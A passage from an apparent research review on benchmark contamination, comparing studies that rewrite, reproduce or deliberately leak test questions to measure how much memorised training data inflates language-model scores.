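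Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article mentions nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers must still add up. One fictitious article describes the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of a council in 1949, and the model is told to use only the article to work out how many years passed between them.

An AI agent drafted the questions for this benchmark and people corrected them, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the questions and answers from an old test, though they may well have memorised the facts. The experiment therefore measures how much familiarity with a subject helps, which is only one way that training could raise a benchmark score.

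The test covered nine models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious articles. The abstract's figure of up to 15.7 points comes from one small model on one type of question.

The researchers also included reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement. On these, the models' score changes ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three of the nine models had a statistically significant fall. The difference between these results and those for questions whose answers changed is the study's best evidence that remembered facts matter. If invented names only made an article harder to read, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question, whereas a remembered answer helps only while it is still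 correct. However, the two sets contain different questions, and those with stable answers may depend less on names and numbers.

Another result suggests that the problem isn't specific to reasoning. When the models only had to find a changed fact in the article and copy it, all nine again scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. The researchers didn't test whether people, or models without the relevant knowledge, find the invented articles harder. The shared structure and the limits on the new numbers make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but a small difference could explain a gap of a few points.

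To test whether models recited what they knew instead of reasoning, Tighidet and colleagues looked at wrong answers on the fictitious articles. They report that 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact. These figures probably understate how often this happened because, according to an appendix, the rate is an average over questions in which a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. The main results fit that calculation.

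For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rate of 2.0% over 300 questions equals six questions on which every wrong answer repeated the real fact. Each question has ten versions, so the true number of such answers could be from 6 to 60 out of 325, or about 2% to 18%. Most errors must still have come from something other than direct recall, but the claim that direct recall is rare is less secure.

A further test kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, in case the invented names had stopped the models from remembering anything. The rates stayed between about 2% and 3%, and what they mean is just as uncertain. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, has searchable training data, and articles whose names occurred more often in that data didn't show larger falls.

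Tighidet and colleagues conclude that there is a "clear memorization bias" but haven't identified its mechanism. Their results make an advantage for familiar material seem likely, but calling it memorisation assumes a cause. A model might also handle familiar names more reliably without remembering any particular fact about them.

### Questions that a model can reproduce

Evaluators can also look for exposure without rewriting questions, by testing whether a model can reproduce some of them and whether it answers those more accurately than the rest. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each new question tested the same knowledge as the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen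 3.7 Plus.

Every model was more accurate on the questions that it had reproduced. The researchers compared the two groups in the usual multiple-choice format and again with the options removed, when the model had to write its own answer:

| | Accuracy on reproduced questions | Accuracy on the others | Difference | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points | 7.6 and 4.3 |
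| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points | 1.7 and 0.9 |

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe this as a memorisation effect that roughly doubles without the options, but the doubling depends on the choice of scale. With options, accuracy is already high, which limits how large the difference in points can be. The last column of the table, calculated from the averages, is less affected by this limit. It shows that in both formats the models did about 1.8 times as well on the questions they had reproduced, so removing the options barely changed their advantage.

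The advantage could arise because the reproduced questions are easier. Suppose four options are all drugs, and one is the standard treatment for a particular disease. A well-informed model can guess that the question describes a patient with that disease, and the same textbook association gives it the answer. It would do well at both reconstructing and answering the question without having seen it before.

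The paper's supplement gives this explanation considerable support. Two independent runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the accepted reproductions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could supply. The prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented details about the patient, so such details had little chance to appear.

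In a second test, the researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the exact wording of the rest, sometimes naming the exam collection the question came from. Naming the collection made no difference to the average overlap with the true wording. Only 10 of 2,160 completions came close to the original text when the prompt named the collection, and 4 when it did not. Some models completed popular riddles far more often in the experiment by Fascendini and colleagues. A model could still remember the answer to an exam question without being able to recite the question.

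The questions that only the larger of a company's two models could answer support the same conclusion. These were presumably among the harder ones, and the larger models reproduced them an average of 6.5 percentage points less often than usual. Combining three exams also accounts for a small part of the advantage. The researchers state that they made the comparison within each exam, but the published figures pool the exams, and models both scored higher and reproduced more questions on the US licensing exam than on the Indian entrance exam. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, pooling accounts for about one point of a six-point difference.

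Nananukul and Kejriwal concede in their discussion that difficulty may explain the result, and note that most correct answers were to questions the models couldn't reproduce. Elsewhere they overstate their findings, for instance by writing that the best models "have most evidently encountered these questions before". Their data show that stronger models are better both at answering exam questions and at guessing them from the options. To separate exposure from difficulty, they would need to compare these models with ones known not to have seen the questions, or calibrate the audit on deliberately contaminated models.

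## Experiments that train models on the original questions

Researchers can remove the uncertainty about a model's training data by contaminating the model themselves. They test it, train it on the original questions and answers, and test it again on both the originals and the rewritten versions. If the training also improves the model's results on the rewritten versions, part of the benefit of having seen a question carries over when the question is rewritten.

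### Comparing results question by question

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models on the original questions from five benchmarks and tested 20 ways of rewriting those questions. They argued that a drop in a contaminated model's accuracy means little without its score before contamination, though other researchers had often judged rewrites by the size of that drop. Even a drop to exactly the pre-contamination score can mislead, because the model may now be getting different questions right.

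They therefore compared results one question at a time. Let R(M, D) be the list of a model M's results on benchmark D, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. D′ is the rewritten benchmark, M′ is the same model after training on the originals, and H is the share of positions at which two lists differ. Their two measures are:

**fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))**

**resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))**

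Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model has the same result in both forms. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model has the same result before and after training on the originals. An invented benchmark of five questions shows how they work:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
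| Clean model, rewrites | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, originals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Contaminated model, rewrites | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The clean model's results on the two forms differ only for question 3, so fidelity is 0.8. Training changes the result on the rewrites only for question 4, so resistance is also 0.8. An untouched benchmark always has a fidelity of 1. Its resistance here is 0.6, because training changes the results for questions 4 and 5.

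Average accuracy makes the rewrite look more successful than it was. The contaminated model scores 100% on the originals and 60% on the rewrites, the same as the clean model's score on the originals. The rewrite appears to have undone the contamination only because two errors cancel out. It made question 3 too hard and left the leaked answer to question 4 usable.

### Twenty ways to rewrite a benchmark

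Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and dropped four after running three contamination detectors. The detectors check for suspiciously predictable wording, a preference for the published order of the questions, and an ability to fill in a missing wrong option. The remaining ten models have 3 to 34 billion parameters. Some of them may still have been contaminated, since a survey that Opoku and Banahene cite found that some detectors can do no better than guessing on pretraining data.

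The researchers contaminated each model in two ways, both of which exposed it to every benchmark question three times. For mild contamination, which imitates an accidental leak, they mixed three copies of each question with 20,000 samples of ordinary instruction data and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, which imitates cheating, they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone.

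Sixteen of the rewriting strategies keep the question's meaning, and four use a language model to write a related question with a different meaning. The table gives average results across the ten models for some of these strategies under mild contamination, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions.

| Strategy | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
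|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Typos | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| New sentence structure | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.882 |
| ITD: added context, new structure, synonyms, reworded options | 0.846 | 0.937 | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| MPA: the same, plus extra and reordered options | 0.719 | 0.921 | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Mimicking: new concept, similar style | 0.763 | 0.951 | 0.696 | 0.912 |
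| Application: a practical problem | 0.728 | 0.951 | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| Analysis: relations between concepts | 0.763 | 0.976 | 0.666 | 0.970 |
| Remember-understand: basic facts | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Replacing words with synonyms and restructuring sentences are the edits closest to BRAINTEASER's semantic variants, because they change the question but not the options. They gave almost no protection. Under mild contamination, the edited versions' resistance was within 0.006 of the unedited benchmark's on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

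Heavier rewriting increased resistance on some benchmarks, but no meaning-preserving strategy had significantly higher resistance than the untouched questions on all five. Heavier rewriting also introduced errors. For example, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

The four meaning-changing strategies had the highest resistance, from 0.912 to 0.979, but fidelity of only 0.655 to 0.766. The paper's text lists the application strategy as one of the two that reached about 0.97, but the table shows that the analysis strategy reached that score instead. According to the abstract, no strategy significantly improved resistance on all benchmarks. This is true of the meaning-preserving strategies, but the researchers tested the meaning-changing ones on only two benchmarks, and all four improved resistance on both.

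None of these four strategies produces a context variant in BRAINTEASER's sense, because none keeps the idea behind the solution and changes only the setting. Mimicking keeps the style but changes the concept, while the other three keep the topic but change the task. For example, one original question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and its analysis version asks how this reaction compares with other acid-base reactions. The high resistance of the analysis versions is therefore not evidence that moving a riddle to a new setting blocks recall.

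### What the two measures leave uncertain

High resistance can simply mean that the new questions are easy, because a question that a model answers correctly both before and after the leak counts in favour of the rewrite. The remember-understand strategy, which asks for basic facts, had the highest resistance on both benchmarks, and easy questions may explain part of that.

Fidelity can also look higher than it should, because results on unrelated questions can match by chance. If a clean model gets 80% of the questions right in each of two unrelated sets, and the questions are paired at random, its results will match on about 68% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A fidelity of around 0.7 may therefore be little better than chance, depending on how accurate the models were.

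Fine-tuning can also change answers for reasons unrelated to the leaked questions. Sun and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the same model before contamination, rather than with a copy trained only on other data, so their resistance scores include these changes. They report that the models kept more than 90% of their earlier correct answers. But on ARC-Challenge, mild contamination changed only about 8% of results even on the unmodified questions, so correct answers that became wrong could account for a large part of the change.

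RepliQA, another of the five benchmarks, largely avoids this problem. It appeared in December 2024 and asks about invented people, places and events. Fidelity was at least 0.957 for every strategy, which suggests that the clean models failed nearly every question in any form. Ordinary fine-tuning can't teach a model invented facts, so most of the changes must come from the leak. The last column of this table is calculated from the published resistance scores under mild contamination:

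| RepliQA questions | Results changed by training | Compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 29.1% | 100% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 29.0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 22.7% | 78% |
| New sentence structure | 22.4% | 77% |
| ITD | 19.9% | 68% |
| MPA | 12.9% | 44% |
| Translated into French | 4.6% | 16% |
| Translated into Chinese | 3.4% | 12% |

More than three-quarters of the effect remained when the questions were reworded with synonyms or a new sentence structure, so the models had mostly stored a link between question and answer, not just the wording. That link helped much less when the questions were in another language. The proportions were nearly the same with intensive contamination.

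Under mild contamination, translation didn't raise resistance on the other four benchmarks, possibly because many of the changed results there had little to do with remembering the questions.

### How much of a leak survives rewording

Opoku and Banahene measured the surviving share more directly in their work on CleanScore. For each of 200 GSM8K problems, a language model drafted two new versions that changed the names, objects and sentence structure but kept the numbers, logic and answer. A program checked that the numbers and answers were intact. The researchers used the private problems, which a language model also drafted under their rules, to estimate the gap from rewriting alone.

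They then planted a leak. They trained four small models on the original wording of 100 of the problems, chosen at random and mixed with 900 other records, and left the other 100 problems out. The rewordings never appeared in the training data. They calculated the effect as:

**effect of the leak = change on leaked problems − change on the other problems**

The subtraction matters because fine-tuning made the models worse at arithmetic. In the first run, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the problems left out of training fell by nine points in both the original and the new wording. Accuracy on the leaked problems in their original wording rose by about 15 points, so the effect of the leak was 24 points. Comparing only the leaked problems' scores before and after training would have understated the effect by over a third.

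The table shows the average effect over four training runs of each model, in percentage points. The last column is the effect on the rewordings divided by the effect on the original wording.

| Model | Original wording | Unseen rewordings | Difference | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 63% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 | 118% |
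| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 32% |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 | 76% |

On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording in the training data and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. Comparing scores on the two forms would show only the 6-point difference and miss an estimated 76% of the effect. For StableLM, the difference would have the wrong sign.

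The 76% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A value above 100% would mean that the leak helped more on the rewordings than on the originals. Additional training runs hardly narrowed the interval because every run used the same 200 problems. Results also varied widely between models, and only OLMo and StableLM individually showed statistically clear gains on the rewordings.

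OLMo is a special case because its accuracy on the held-out problems fell by 34 points in one run. Much of its apparent gain therefore came from retaining the ability to solve the leaked problems. The average doesn't depend on OLMo, though, since the surviving share is 74% without it.

The estimate is also close to the 77% and 78% for light rewording on RepliQA. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since the benchmarks and measures differ, but both experiments contradict the idea that models that have memorised an answer will usually fail a semantic variant of the question.

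A smaller experiment with 120 problems suggests that a form gap can also appear without memory of particular questions. Opoku and Banahene trained two models, with 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, on the originals of half the problems. This widened the form gap by 2.0 and 4.3 points compared with training on other arithmetic problems, though only the 2.0-point increase was statistically clear. The gap was not clearly concentrated on the half used for training. The models apparently learned how the benchmark phrases its problems, which helped them with originals they had never seen. Riddles also have a recognisable style, so a model that has read many of them might gain a similar advantage on BRAINTEASER's originals.

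The researchers also tested five released models that they had not contaminated. The form gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and none met their standard for claiming exposure. They don't conclude that the models are clean, because the leaks they planted often left gaps of about this size.

### A failed leak and an invisible one

On ARC-Challenge, Opoku and Banahene reworded only the question and kept the four options word for word, as BRAINTEASER's semantic variants do. The model receives the question without a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

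Their first attempt to simulate a leak failed. The training records listed the options and gave the answer as a letter, but the scoring doesn't use letters. StableLM learned to favour the first option listed and chose it for 68% of the leaked questions. Its accuracy on them fell by 18 points, while its accuracy on the other questions rose by four. The training loss, which falls as a model learns its training data, dropped from 1.01 to 0.16 and so did not reveal the failure.

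The researchers had set in advance how much accuracy on the leaked wording had to rise for the leak to count as successful. The result fell far short, so they concluded that the experiment could not show whether a leak's effect persists when the questions are reworded. Their plan had also ruled out further ARC studies, but they ran another, arguing that the training records were at fault, and disclosed the departure.

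This time, each record gave the question followed by the text of the correct option. The leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and by 51 on the rewordings. The model answered all 100 leaked questions correctly in their original wording and 98 after rewording, a form gap of 2 points. The test would therefore have missed the contamination, even though the model had memorised 100 answers. The correct option's text is the same in both forms, so the model only had to find it among the options.

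To remove that clue, the researchers also reworded the options, which was possible for 176 of the 200 questions. The leak then raised accuracy by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs, compared with 48 points on the original wording. These figures don't reliably show what share of the gain survives rewording, because accuracy on the original wording had reached 100% and could rise no further. The new options had also been checked for faults only by a language model, not by a person. But when the researchers repeated the training without any leaked questions, the estimated effect was at most 2 points on every form, so the training procedure alone can't explain the gains.

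BRAINTEASER's semantic variants share the weakness of the ARC questions with unchanged options. But as the failed leak showed, a stored answer helps only if the model can use it in the test. Riddle websites give the answer as a phrase, like the training records in the successful leak. A model that has to reply with an option's letter must still match the phrase to one of the options, and a weak model may fail to do this.

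### Large gaps in clean models

A wide form gap is no more conclusive than a narrow one. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed answers released by the creators of *ConStat*. According to Opoku and Banahene, the answers came from 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with known amounts of contamination. The questions came from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU.

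Xiao and Cheng calculated each model's form gap between originals and paraphrases, and corrected it using the gap of a clean base model. The corrected gap grew with the amount of contamination and reached 18.7 points in models trained on the test set. In models trained only on the benchmarks' official training questions, it was −1.2 points, so ordinary practice on the same task did not widen the gap.

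The correction is essential because paraphrasing alone produces a 21-point gap on HellaSwag in this reanalysis's clean models, which is larger than the corrected gap from leaking the test set. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how reliably models answer reworded questions, reports that rewording changes results in both directions, which memorised benchmark wording alone can't explain.

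The 18.7-point gap doesn't contradict the 6-point difference in the CleanScore experiments, because the models, benchmarks and doses were different. A gap of any size also doesn't show how much the leak raised scores on the paraphrases, which Xiao and Cheng didn't report.

How much this omission matters depends on what counts as contamination. *ConStat* defines it as inflated performance that doesn't generalise, for instance to rephrased questions. By that definition, the gains that carried over to rewordings in the CleanScore experiments wouldn't count as contamination if the comparison used rephrased questions. They would still mislead someone who wants to know whether a model can solve new problems. The definition also allows comparisons with newly generated questions or with another benchmark for the same task, where a leaked answer should help little.

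### Why equal averages don't show restored ability

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that errors cancelled out in a real contaminated model as they do in the five-question example. They studied methods that leave the benchmark unchanged but alter how the model chooses each word, so that it can't simply recite a memorised solution. Other researchers had judged such methods by whether the contaminated model's average score returned to the clean model's.

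Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Without any correction, its average score differed from the clean model's by 32 percentage points. LNE-blocking, which adjusts how strongly it suppresses memorised answers according to how contaminated each question appears to be, reduced the difference to 2.4 points.

The researchers then sampled 50 answers to every problem and compared how often each model solved it. LNE-blocking left performance inflated on some problems and pushed it too low on others. Averaged over all the problems, the inflation was 10.4 points and the shortfall was 8.4. These errors added up to 18.8 points, but they mostly offset each other, so the net difference was 2.1 points.

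The clean model rarely solved most of the problems, so a method could score fairly well by making the contaminated model fail everything. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight. On this measure, where zero means that every problem is solved as often as the clean model solved it, LNE-blocking scored 0.293, hardly better than the 0.326 for doing nothing. The researchers' own method scored best of those they tried, at 0.191, but this was still far from zero.

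Hou and colleagues didn't test rewritten benchmarks, but the same calculation applies to them. A contaminated model can score the same on rewritten questions as the clean model does on the originals if the points it loses on questions that became harder offset the points it gains from leaked answers that still work. Only a question-by-question comparison would show this.

Such a comparison needs more than one answer per question if the model samples its answers at random. When the researchers sampled two answers to each problem from the same clean model, the results disagreed on 19% of the problems. With only one answer per problem in each batch, a rewrite that blocked recall completely would therefore have a resistance of only about 0.81. With 50 answers per problem in each batch, the estimated success rates differed by an average of 4 points. Sun and colleagues avoided this noise on their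 multiple-choice benchmarks by taking the option with the highest probability.

### Small fine-tuned models and large pretrained ones

All these leaks happened during fine-tuning, at or near the end of training, with little or no later training to make the model forget. Real leaks often happen in pretraining, where a question may appear once or hundreds of times among trillions of words. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The four used for the 76% estimate had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest in the experiment by Sun and colleagues had 34 billion.

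Evidence is mixed on whether leaked questions in pretraining data raise benchmark scores. *The Contamination Paradox* notes that scores on a leaked benchmark rise with the size of the model and the number of copies in its pretraining data. But it also cites Bordt and colleagues (2025), who found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, those trained on far more text than is usual for their size. Frontier models are commonly trained this way, so a few copies of a question might have little effect on them.

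Some current models have nevertheless memorised test questions during pretraining. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 98.0% to 92.7% when the researchers counted the questions it had reproduced as wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's score didn't change. Real contamination can therefore differ greatly between models and affect only a small part of a benchmark, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their models on every question.

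The surviving share could also be different in large models. A larger model might connect a reworded question to the original more easily, so more of the leak's effect would survive. It might also solve most of the questions without a leak, so a leak would raise its score less. Old riddles appear on the web in many wordings, and a model trained on several wordings of a riddle may depend less on any one. The 76% is good evidence that a leak's effect can survive rewording, but a poor estimate of how much survives in GPT-4 or its successors.

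### The missing experiment on context variants

Nobody seems to have trained a model on BRAINTEASER's originals alone and then tested it on their context variants. The nearest BRAINTEASER results come from the SemEval contest, where teams trained models on all three forms of some puzzles and tested them on other puzzles. Those results can show whether a trick carries over between unrelated riddles, but not whether knowing the answer to the cowboy riddle helps a model answer the pilot version. Researchers have also deliberately contaminated models that read images and then altered the pictures, but those changes keep the setting and change the correct answer.

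Researchers could test this with the design of the CleanScore experiments, training a model on half of the 373 original puzzles and comparing how much its accuracy on both kinds of variant changes for that half and for the other half. If the model had stored only answers, its accuracy on the puzzles it was trained on should rise for the semantic variants and stay about the same for the context variants. A rise on the context variants of those puzzles would mean that the model had learned something from the originals that it could use in a new setting, such as the trick to a puzzle.

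BRAINTEASER is only large enough to detect a sizeable effect. With 100 GSM8K problems in each half, the 95% interval for the gain on the original wording extended about 14 points either side of the estimate. BRAINTEASER would have about 186 puzzles in each half, which would narrow this to about 11 points either side if the variation were similar.

The experiment would also need a model that doesn't already know the riddles. Hou and colleagues included Pythia-12B in their experiments partly because its training data is public, so researchers can search it for test questions. A similar search for the riddles would show which ones the model had probably been trained on, but a model old or small enough not to know most of them might also be too weak to learn the trick.

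## When the rewritten questions are themselves in the training data

A rewritten question tests for recall only if neither the new version nor something very like it was in the model's training data. The experiments in the previous section leaked the original questions into training data and then tested models on rewordings. Rewordings can leak too, and the filters that developers use to keep test questions out of training data do little to stop them.

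### Rewordings that pass the filters

The usual filter deletes training text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test question. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 characters. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that reworded questions easily get past such a filter. They had a language model reword each test question, and tried again if the filter flagged the result. For example, the opening of one GSM8K problem changed from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

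They then trained small models on the rewordings and tested them on the originals, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 36.0 | 81.1 |

The scores put these models level with GPT-4, then the leading model, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and options also raised the larger Llama's score on the English originals, to 80.9%. Sun and colleagues found that translation removed most of the effect of a leak, but they trained their models on each question three times, while Yang and colleagues trained on the MMLU rewordings 16 times. Yang and colleagues' training data included a rewording of every test question, so their experiment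 can't distinguish remembered answers from a better grasp of the task.

Yang and colleagues also found reworded benchmark questions in public training data. A sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, contained versions of 18.9% of the HumanEval problems. The MATH benchmark's own training set contained versions of 79 of its test questions. One test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the reworded version in the training set asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

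### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, made a much larger search of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes, in three steps:

1. A language model converted every passage and every test question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists.
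2. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, all from the 0.1% of passages closest to the problem.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it accepted.

| Benchmark | Questions | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python problems for beginners | Duplicates of every problem |
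| CodeForces | Competitive programming problems | Duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles, few reworded ones |
| MuSR | Long murder mysteries | None |

A "semantic duplicate" in this study is any training item that would teach a model enough to solve the test question. Among the confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63% had different problem statements but the same algorithm, and only 10% were paraphrases in the same language. Most of the duplicates are therefore closer to context variants than to semantic variants. One MBPP problem, for example, is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list, and the same method solves both.

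Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates, but false alarms could also have inflated the counts. A problem counts as contaminated if any of up to 500 candidates is judged a duplicate, so even rare false alarms add up. If every dataset supplied its full hundred candidates per problem, the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs are about one in 200 of the candidates, and a few dozen hand-labelled non-duplicates are too few to rule out an error rate of that size. The recheck should have removed many false alarms. The MBPP figure is more reliable because the closest matches alone contained duplicates of 90% of the problems.

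No published filter caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. These rates slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and presumably removed the easy cases.

Looser word matching catches some questions that an exact search misses. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search tool that allows for similar words, insertions and deletions, and used it to look for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks in 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text. An exact search flagged 338 of the questions. The looser search flagged 36 more, and the researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be genuine matches.

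Eighteen of the 29 were near-copies, some differing only by a comma. An MMLU question about direct and alternating current breaks off at "charges flow", and a web page contains almost the same sentence with the ending "in one direction". The other 11 had the same template with different details. A MATH question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The web text has 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The answers are 18 and 79, so a model can reuse the method but not the number. The tool compares individual words and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it would miss most context variants.

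Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test the model instead. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reworded mathematics problems that four models could complete word for word. The same completion test then flagged only 4% to 19% of the reworded versions. Their own detector, which tracks how early a model settles on an answer as it processes a question, flagged 56% to 93%. But its uncontaminated examples came from newer collections, so it may partly be detecting which collection a problem came from. When they trained a model until it could complete 78.5% of the target problems exactly, the detector flagged only 45%.

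### What training on the duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues next trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The MuSR duplicates were new stories with the same underlying logic and the same culprit. In the most heavily changed version, all the evidence about the innocent suspect was new. Each training example included a worked solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

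The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each benchmark's control is a related benchmark: another set of detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training data | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, most changed stories | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
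| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten problems | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Training on the changed stories raised MuSR accuracy by 22 points on questions with no duplicate in the training data, while the control stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that a gain extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on passages that resembled MuSR without duplicating it hardly changed the score.

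Only MuSR shows the pattern clearly, and its control is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to the 24% expected from guessing on the control, so the stories may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on the ZebraLogic paraphrases brought no clear gain. Training on the rewritten MBPP problems raised scores more on the control than on MBPP itself, which is the opposite of what shallow learning would produce.

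A second experiment used a more realistic dose. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR and mixed 500 duplicates into 10,000 examples of ordinary training data. Each cell below gives accuracy on the duplicated half, then on the other half, after ten passes:

| Model | No duplicates | Changed stories | Exact copies |
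|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

The changed stories raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. This much duplication is realistic for one question but perhaps not for a whole benchmark, because duplicating 125 questions at once made MuSR stories 5% of the training data. The models also had a lot of room to improve, since they started between 50% and 56%, and guessing between the two suspects in each mystery gives 50%. Part of Olmo's gain comes from a decline in the comparison model, which had scored 57.4% on the other half after five passes.

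### Recall or learning

After training on exact copies of half the questions, Qwen3.5 solved all of that half and three-quarters of the rest. Training on versions with changed stories left a gap of only 3 points between the halves, and in the first experiment there was practically none. Opoku and Banahene's measure, which subtracts the improvement on questions that weren't leaked, would therefore show almost no effect in the first experiment, although the score rose by more than 20 points.

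A stored answer can't explain a gain on questions that the model never saw in any form. The model must have learned something that the mysteries share, perhaps how they distribute clues about means, motive and opportunity. That would be a trick for solving this one kind of story. The score would then be inflated as a measure of how well the model reasons about evidence in general, but not as a measure of how well it solves MuSR mysteries.

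The experiment also doesn't show whether duplication mattered. Training on newly generated mysteries, unrelated to any test question, might have worked just as well, and the comparison with merely similar passages doesn't rule this out. The quality of the worked solutions made some difference. In a shorter version of the experiment, models reached about 86% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 82% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

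On easy benchmarks, it is even harder to separate contamination from legitimate training data. One MBPP problem asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function with the textbook formula. A model trained without any code like this could hardly program. Yang and colleagues found two GSM8K problems about family ages, one in the training set and one in the test set, that differed in little but names and numbers, and they left a similar question open.

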